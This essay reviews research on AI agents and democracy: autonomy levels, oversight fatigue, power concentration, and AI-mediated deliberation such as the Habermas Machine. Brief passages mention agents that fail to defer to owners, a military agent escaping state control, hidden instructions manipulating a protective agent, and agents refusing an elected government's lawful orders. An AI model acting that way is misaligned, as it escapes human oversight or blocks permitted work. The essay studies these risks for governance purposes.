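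Later researchers have developed the argument. De Miguel Velázquez, in *Beyond Templates*, writes that interaction risks account for most real-world AI harms, yet safety tests still neglect them. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Require User-Centered Auditing* (2026) warns that simulations and broad demographic categories can miss harms that depend on one user's history with a system. That is also a problem for Ibrahim's group, whose main alternative to overly dangerous experiments is simulated users.

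### Cyberattacks and obedient officials

Attackers could use agents against the records, payment systems and voting technology that a democracy needs to carry out its decisions. Lazar and Cuéllar do not know whether agents will help attackers or defenders more. But even if defenders gain more overall, attackers can still use known flaws against the many businesses that neglect security.

Authoritarian states may benefit most from using AI agents in cyberattacks. Lazar and Cuéllar think these states have so far used cyberattacks against democracies more effectively than democracies have against them, partly because they control their own digital infrastructure more tightly. Agents could add to that advantage because an attacker with enough computing power could run a great many at once.

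Governments could misuse AI agents without any attack. A president's orders now pass through officials and soldiers, some of whom may refuse to carry them out. Agents that ran much of the administration or the armed forces would remove that check. Chenoweth found that successful protest movements win over officials and soldiers, which they could not do if agents had replaced those people.

Developers could train agents to refuse some orders, but Lazar and Cuéllar warn that an agent that blocked the lawful programme of an elected government would also be undemocratic, and that whoever decided which orders it refused would have power over the state. They add that leaders could seize emergency powers if agents helped terrorists to develop weapons, if a state lost control of a military agent, or if an arms race seemed to justify curbing freedoms.

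### How much should an agent do alone?

Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, offer a way to keep people involved. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to act without its user, and treat it as a choice rather than an automatic result of greater ability. Their five levels correspond to five roles for the user. Suppose a travel agent built on one language model, with access to the same websites and payment card throughout, receives a request for a trip to Chicago for under $900:

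| Level | User's role | How the booking works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the trip and compares flights. The agent suggests searches or summarises fare rules, and books only what the user tells it to. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent looks for flights while the user finds a hotel, and the user can take over the flight search at any time. |
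| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the planning and booking, but asks whether the user would rather leave later or save $80. The user can request changes but may be unable to take over. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent picks the flight and hotel. It contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission to pay. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent chooses and pays. If an airline rejects the card, it tries another way. The user can read a log and switch the agent off, but cannot change its choices. |

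They propose "autonomy certificates" that would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The issuer could be a government agency, nonprofit or company. A developer would give the issuer a private copy of the agent and evidence that it stays within a certain level, and the issuer would test the agent before granting the certificate. The developer would need to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new setting.

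To find an agent's level, Feng and colleagues would first have it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it fell short of a chosen success rate, they would add a little more human help each round until it reached that rate. This test measures how much help an agent needs, which can differ from how much control it gives its user. An AI travel agent that bought tickets without asking, but often for the wrong dates, would fail the first round and receive a level below 5, even though it was acting with full autonomy. A certificate based on that result would hide the danger.

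Other researchers have adopted the levels and proposed changes. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them to classify agents that organisations build for themselves, with stricter controls at higher levels. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds a separate scale for what an agent is able to do, because human approval does not make an action, such as buying a non-refundable ticket, reversible. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes a rival scale for how much accountability an organisation is willing to accept for an agent. It predicts that most real applications will stay at the lower three levels, where people still start or supervise the work.

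At level 4, much depends on whether users read what they approve. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests may be harmless, but people also tire of answering them. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, newer users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by their 750th session. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble. That may be adequate for writing code, but an official who supervised an agent this way while it canceled benefits could miss many wrongful decisions.

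Levels 3 and 4 also depend on the agent consulting the user at the right times. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that could send email and run commands, but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond their abilities or when to defer to their owner. Software, rather than the user, can check an agent's actions. The programmer Simon Willison thinks this is safer than constant requests for approval, but points out that Anthropic's version still missed 11% of cases.

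### Who has power, and where to intervene

The proposed AI Power Disparity Index would track the concentration of power that Lazar and Cuéllar fear. Its designers, who include Lazar, would compare at least four groups: technology companies, governments, universities and civil society. For each pair, they would record one group's resources, how it uses them to influence the other, which of the other's actions it can affect, how much more or less likely it makes those actions, and the burden on each side. For example, a company with a popular AI travel agent can use its data and model to rank hotels, which changes the odds that a customer will book a particular one. This puts almost no burden on the company, while a customer who wants to avoid its influence has to search by hand.

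The index's designers have completed the theory, but nobody has measured any of this for the index yet. They recommend that experts from all four groups choose the indicators through repeated anonymous surveys. For now, they infer that technology companies are gaining power, partly because hardware is getting cheaper and capable models are widely available. Lazar and Cuéllar draw almost the opposite conclusion from similar trends, which they think could help citizens build their own agents. A working index would help settle this disagreement. In the meantime, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents, including how much autonomy they have and how people can control them.

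In *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, Mulligan, Marda and Wang think regulators should start with a harm and look for everything that contributes to it. They think regulators too often start with something a model can do, imagine how it might lead to harm, and then ask the developer to fix the model. After Hurricane Katrina broke the levees in New Orleans, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths.

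Their main example is the sharing of sexual images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Model developers can test and filter what their systems produce. Companies that compile training data can remove real images with the help of organisations such as StopNCII, which works directly with victims. Payment firms can refuse to serve websites that sell the images, and a 2025 US law requires platforms to take down images that victims report. No AI company could do all this alone, and one with a product to sell is poorly placed to decide what counts as abuse. Mulligan and colleagues therefore want outside experts to take part, with public funding. They would make businesses that use AI responsible for the risks of their particular uses, rather than for every conceivable risk.

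This approach suits harms that have already happened, because investigators can trace their causes. It is less helpful for a new kind of cyberattack, where a model's abilities may be the only warning. The essay describes model testing as necessary but argues against relying on it. The same objection applies to autonomy certificates. A regulator could certify every agent in a market and still miss the harm they cause by interacting, although Feng's group ties each certificate to a particular setting.

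### Agents on the citizen's side

Lazar and Cuéllar would rebuild courts, parties and public media before relying on any technical remedy. They would also restrict surveillance by law and make companion providers prove that their products do not manipulate people. But they think agents could help as well, in three overlapping roles:

- **Cognitive prosthetics** would help people act on their considered goals instead of passing urges, or work out what those goals are. One could choose what to show its user from several social networks, so that no platform controlled the user's attention.
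- **Shields** would protect people from surveillance, cyberattacks and manipulative companions.
- **Advocates** would assert people's rights, for example against lawsuits meant to exhaust them, and represent groups that lack the staff to speak for themselves.

These agents could themselves be manipulated. A shield has to read hostile material, and an attacker can hide instructions in it, which is the danger that worries Willison most. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) raises a similar concern about agents that represent people's political preferences, because what they read from citizens or other agents can change their behaviour.

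Lazar and Cuéllar also say citizens must not hand over the core of democracy, even to a perfect agent. Members of an excluded minority may gain influence if an agent speaks for them, but they are still not taking part. Citizens who form a common purpose together may come to take one another's interests seriously, which they would not do if software merely calculated a compromise. The losers in a collective decision need to see how the others reached it and be able to challenge it. Publishing a model's inner workings would not help, because ordinary citizens could not understand them.

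Agents may therefore inform people and help them organise, but not decide for them. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Lazar and Cuéllar want AI advocates to form coalitions with other people's agents, and those coalitions might settle most of an agenda before any citizen saw it.

Their hopes also depend on who can obtain good agents. In 2025 they saw many companies competing to build powerful models and the cost of using them falling quickly. They contrasted this with the early days of computing, when engineers controlled every use of the machine. But they warned that a few large companies might buy up their rivals.

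Several companies publish models that anyone can download, so a civic group can build an agent without asking a large company's permission. But in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic still depended heavily on investment from the biggest technology companies. A model also often performs better with more computing power, so a rich user could run a stronger agent than a poor user could.

Lazar and Cuéllar argue that citizens need only a model that is good enough, not the best one. That is probably true of an agent that explains a bill or helps someone claim a benefit. It is less convincing for agents that act as shields or as advocates in court, because they have to compete with whatever the other side is using.

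## Can AI improve or replace democratic institutions?

The agents that Lazar and Cuéllar describe would each work for one citizen or organisation. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, consider a system that works for a whole group and drafts statements that its members can accept. They start from what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. A democracy should count everyone's voice equally, include as many people as possible, and have them think carefully about the issues, but existing methods tend to sacrifice one of these goals:

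- **Elections** are equal and inclusive, but voters need not deliberate.
- **Online forums** allow many people to deliberate, but organised interests can dominate them.
- **Deliberative polls**, in which a representative sample of citizens studies and discusses an issue, are equal and thoughtful but hard to run on a large scale.

Tessler and colleagues think AI mediation could ease the trilemma, because software can read far more opinions than a human mediator can. Their main example is the Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's language-model system for finding statements that people with differing opinions can agree on. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. All eleven authors list DeepMind as an affiliation, so they are assessing their own company's system.

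### How the Habermas Machine works

Each participant privately writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Participants never talk to one another. One language model reads the paragraphs and drafts candidate group statements (16 in the published experiments). A second model predicts how each participant would rank the statements, based on what that person wrote. The system then runs a simulated election, using the predicted rankings as ballots.

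The system repeats this process to produce several winning statements. The participants rank these themselves and write critiques of the top-ranked one. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the participants vote again.

Suppose that Amira wants 16-year-olds to vote, Ben does not, and Chloe would like to try the idea on a small scale. The system drafts three statements: (A) lower the voting age for all elections, (B) lower it for local elections only, and (C) keep it at 18. It predicts these rankings:

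| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | A | B | C |
| Ben | C | B | A |
| Chloe | B | A | C |

Each statement has one first-place vote, so counting only first choices would produce a tie. The Habermas Machine compares the statements in pairs instead. Ben and Chloe prefer B to A, while Amira and Chloe prefer B to C. B beats each of the others two to one, so it wins. With different ballots, A might beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. The voting rule, the Schulze method, resolves such circles by comparing how decisive the victories are. It also stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote.

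Ben might then object that a local trial is pointless if nobody studies the results. A revised statement could add a review after the trial.

A wrong prediction can change the outcome. If the second model predicted incorrectly that Chloe preferred A to B, A would win both of its contests, and the system would choose A, Ben's last choice. Tessler and colleagues therefore want the predictions to be equally accurate for everyone, and they suggest showing them to participants, who could then correct them. Equal accuracy is difficult to achieve because language models may misread people who write in non-standard English.

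### The 2024 experiments

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues published *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* in Science in October 2024. It reports experiments with 5,734 UK residents, most of whom worked in groups of about five and discussed three questions in an hour.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. They trained the mediators and paid them a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, though not significantly fairer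 as summaries of the group's opinions. The mediators were amateurs, so the result does not show that the machine would outperform a professional.

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the minority's share of a group from the majority's, so a group that split four to one would score 60 points (80% minus 20%). After using the machine, groups scored about eight points higher on average, and in one set of groups the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Another 372 people read one another's opinions without a mediator and did not converge, so exposure to other views does not explain the change. But groups also seemed to converge when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so mediation may matter more than whether a machine does it.

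Minorities gained influence over the text. They made up 29% of participants on average, and the researchers estimated that their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in those revised after the critiques. But participants' own opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Finally, the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that organises citizens' assemblies, recruited a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine issues, without the expert testimony that most citizens' assemblies include. Groups again converged. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%, but opinions on Brexit did not change.

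### Scale, trust and the purpose of agreement

The case for AI mediation depends on groups much larger than five. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would look for agreement at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. If the machine combined all 1,000 opinions at once, residents would struggle to tell whether it had invented some of them, and it might win broad support with a bland statement.

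But this method could lose unusual concerns. If ten residents with the same worry sat at ten different tables, each table might drop it before anyone noticed that people at other tables shared it. The residents could object in their critiques, but the experiments did not test whether a minority concern survives several levels of mediation.

Tessler and colleagues also acknowledge that participants might misrepresent their opinions to influence the result, and that people who never meet may not develop trust or empathy. They do not know whether people would take part in good faith if the outcome decided a real political question. The machine does not check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement.

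A later paper, *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Unlike the British participants, they had not seen any of the AI's work. People may come to like AI mediation once they try it, but if sceptics stay away, the process will be less inclusive.

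Another limit, according to *Habermolt* (2026), is that participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. The paper proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. This would save time, but it faces Lazar and Cuéllar's objection that people whose agents speak for them are not taking part.

Other critics question the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not want to steer deliberation towards consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of training data and voting method reflects a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement of common ground can say where a group disagrees, and that participants remain free to reject it. This answers the objection that the system forces consensus, but a system that selects the statement with the most predicted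 support may still favour a pleasant, vague one over an uncomfortable account of the disagreement.

### Farrell and Han's objection

Farrell and Han think that research on AI and democracy has focused too much on mini-publics, randomly selected groups of citizens who meet for a limited time to deliberate on a public question. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has argued that such groups can reach legitimate decisions and speculated that AI could let much of the population take part in them. Farrell and Han think this idea appeals to engineers because it treats politics as a matter of combining opinions efficiently. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Farrell writes that many people in AI would prefer a democracy "that gets rid of the politics".

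*Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) offers some independent support for the complaint. It reviews the work of ten teams that OpenAI funded to design ways for the public to influence AI. It finds that the teams shared several largely unspoken assumptions, and encourages other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

Farrell and Han argue that people mostly enter politics as members of groups and work out what they want through those groups. Following the philosopher John Dewey, they use the term "democratic public" for a lasting group that forms around a shared problem and acts on it together. Its members can bargain over their interests, both with one another and with rival groups, whereas participants in an ideal deliberation would set their interests aside.

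This bargaining depends on the losers expecting another chance. A party that loses an election has much more reason to give up power if it believes that it could win a fair contest next time and that the winners would then step down too. A mini-public can recommend a good policy, but its members soon go home, so they cannot build this kind of trust between rivals over many years.

Farrell and Han's main example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes Islamic centres, churches, Black barbershops, rural white workers and about 500 childcare centres. In 2022 the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, ending the constitutional right to abortion. The coalition's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim and barbershop members and some of its rural members supported the ruling. ISAIAH's organisers had been meeting for four hours every other Monday to negotiate such differences,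 and its leaders also met monthly. After difficult discussions, the coalition stayed together. The next year it helped pass a large package of social legislation, although its allies had only a one-seat majority in the state Senate.

ISAIAH is a single success story, told largely by its former director. Farrell and Han acknowledge that most political groups are not like it, and that lasting groups can also damage democracy, as civic associations did when they helped the Nazis rise in Germany. Their evidence against mini-publics is thin too. They cite President Macron's assemblies in France, which appear to have done little to reduce discontent. But Ireland's Citizens' Assembly helped prepare the 2018 referendum that ended the country's constitutional ban on abortion. Parties, campaigners and voters still had to bring about that change, which fits Farrell and Han's more moderate claim that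 mini-publics can supplement political competition but not replace it.

### Twenty years of argument about kidneys

Both essays discuss the same case from David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code*. American doctors, patients and donor families argued for years over an algorithm for allocating kidneys for transplant. The weight it gave to factors such as age could determine who lived. They eventually reached a compromise that most could accept.

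Tessler and colleagues admire the compromise and say its "only serious limitation" was that it took 20 years. They hope AI could provide such guidance much faster. Farrell and Han, who say the compromise took a decade, think the long dispute turned the people involved into a public. Doctors and scientists dominated at first but had to make room for patients. Because the groups kept meeting, they came to understand one another and developed a sense of common purpose.

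If a machine had proposed the same formula in a week, the losers might not have accepted it. But Farrell and Han do not weigh the harm of the delay to patients, who lived or died under the old rules while the argument continued.

A field experiment could help settle the disagreement. Researchers could find groups with opposing interests and a real decision to make, such as tenants and landlords, and randomly assign some to use AI mediation and others to negotiate as usual. They could return two years later, preferably after a new conflict, to see whether the losers still accepted the decision and were willing to bargain again. If the groups that used AI did just as well on both measures, much of the slowness of ordinary negotiation would look unnecessary. If their agreements broke down sooner, Farrell and Han's case would be much stronger. The 2024 experiments cannot settle this because they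 brought people together briefly, with no real decision at stake, and measured their opinions straight afterwards.

The two sides partly agree. Farrell and Han call the Habermas Machine "genuinely new" and suggest it might help groups with competing interests find a common purpose.

### Would AGI put an end to politics?

In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi make a similar argument about government as a whole. The essay cites *AI and Democratic Publics*, but it probably does not belong to the symposium series, because the Knight Institute's *Occasional Papers* page lists it in a separate series.

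Farrell and Shalizi compare AI with markets and bureaucracies because all of them simplify a world too complex for any one person to understand. A price condenses information about supply and demand, a census category condenses the circumstances of many households, and a language model condenses an enormous body of writing. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues had already argued that such models are best understood as a way for people to use information that others have accumulated, rather than primarily as intelligent agents.

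Every simplification leaves something out, which can benefit some people at the expense of others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers would not have to inspect every load. The owners of grain elevators, who bought from farmers, mixed just enough good grain into poorer grain to sell it at a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how such a technical system hurt them. Farrell and Shalizi think people harmed by AI may have the same difficulty.

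Some enthusiasts hope that AGI will free government from human imperfections by replacing officials with agents that carry out a leader's orders exactly. Lazar and Cuéllar fear that kind of obedience, but Farrell and Shalizi doubt it is achievable. One of them asked a person close to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, whether firing so many experts would harm national security. The person replied that it would not matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway.

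Their main objection is that officials have to choose between conflicting goals as well as carry out orders. During the Depression, the US agency that ran public works had to balance immediate help for the unemployed against spending that would stimulate the economy. A more intelligent system might predict the effects of each choice more accurately, but it could not calculate how much of one goal to give up for the other. That is a political decision, and the people who lose from it will contest it.

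They also expect officials to manipulate AI, as officials already do with statistics. China's leaders have judged provincial officials by economic growth, so some officials have falsified the figures. If leaders relied on AI-written reports instead, officials could slant the documents behind them. AI can also fail when the information is honest, because statistical models work best on common cases. A model that summarises thousands of public comments might identify the main opinions but miss the one comment that describes a new problem.

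Farrell and Shalizi accept that AI could make government work better in some ways, for example by translating between the jargons of different military services or combining records scattered across many offices. They tentatively predict that bureaucracies using language models will be harder to control than enthusiasts hope or critics fear.

Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier, whose work they criticise, are more optimistic about AGI. The three argue that it could overcome the limits of human attention and make decisions more predictable, but accept that it could also make government harder to understand and reduce individual freedom.

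Farrell and Shalizi's argument about conflicting goals holds however capable AI becomes. Their argument about unusual cases is weaker, because human officials also handle such cases badly, and Farrell and Shalizi do not show that future systems would do worse. The need for political choices also does not guarantee that many people will take part in them. An autocrat could rank the government's goals alone and have AI agents apply that ranking everywhere.
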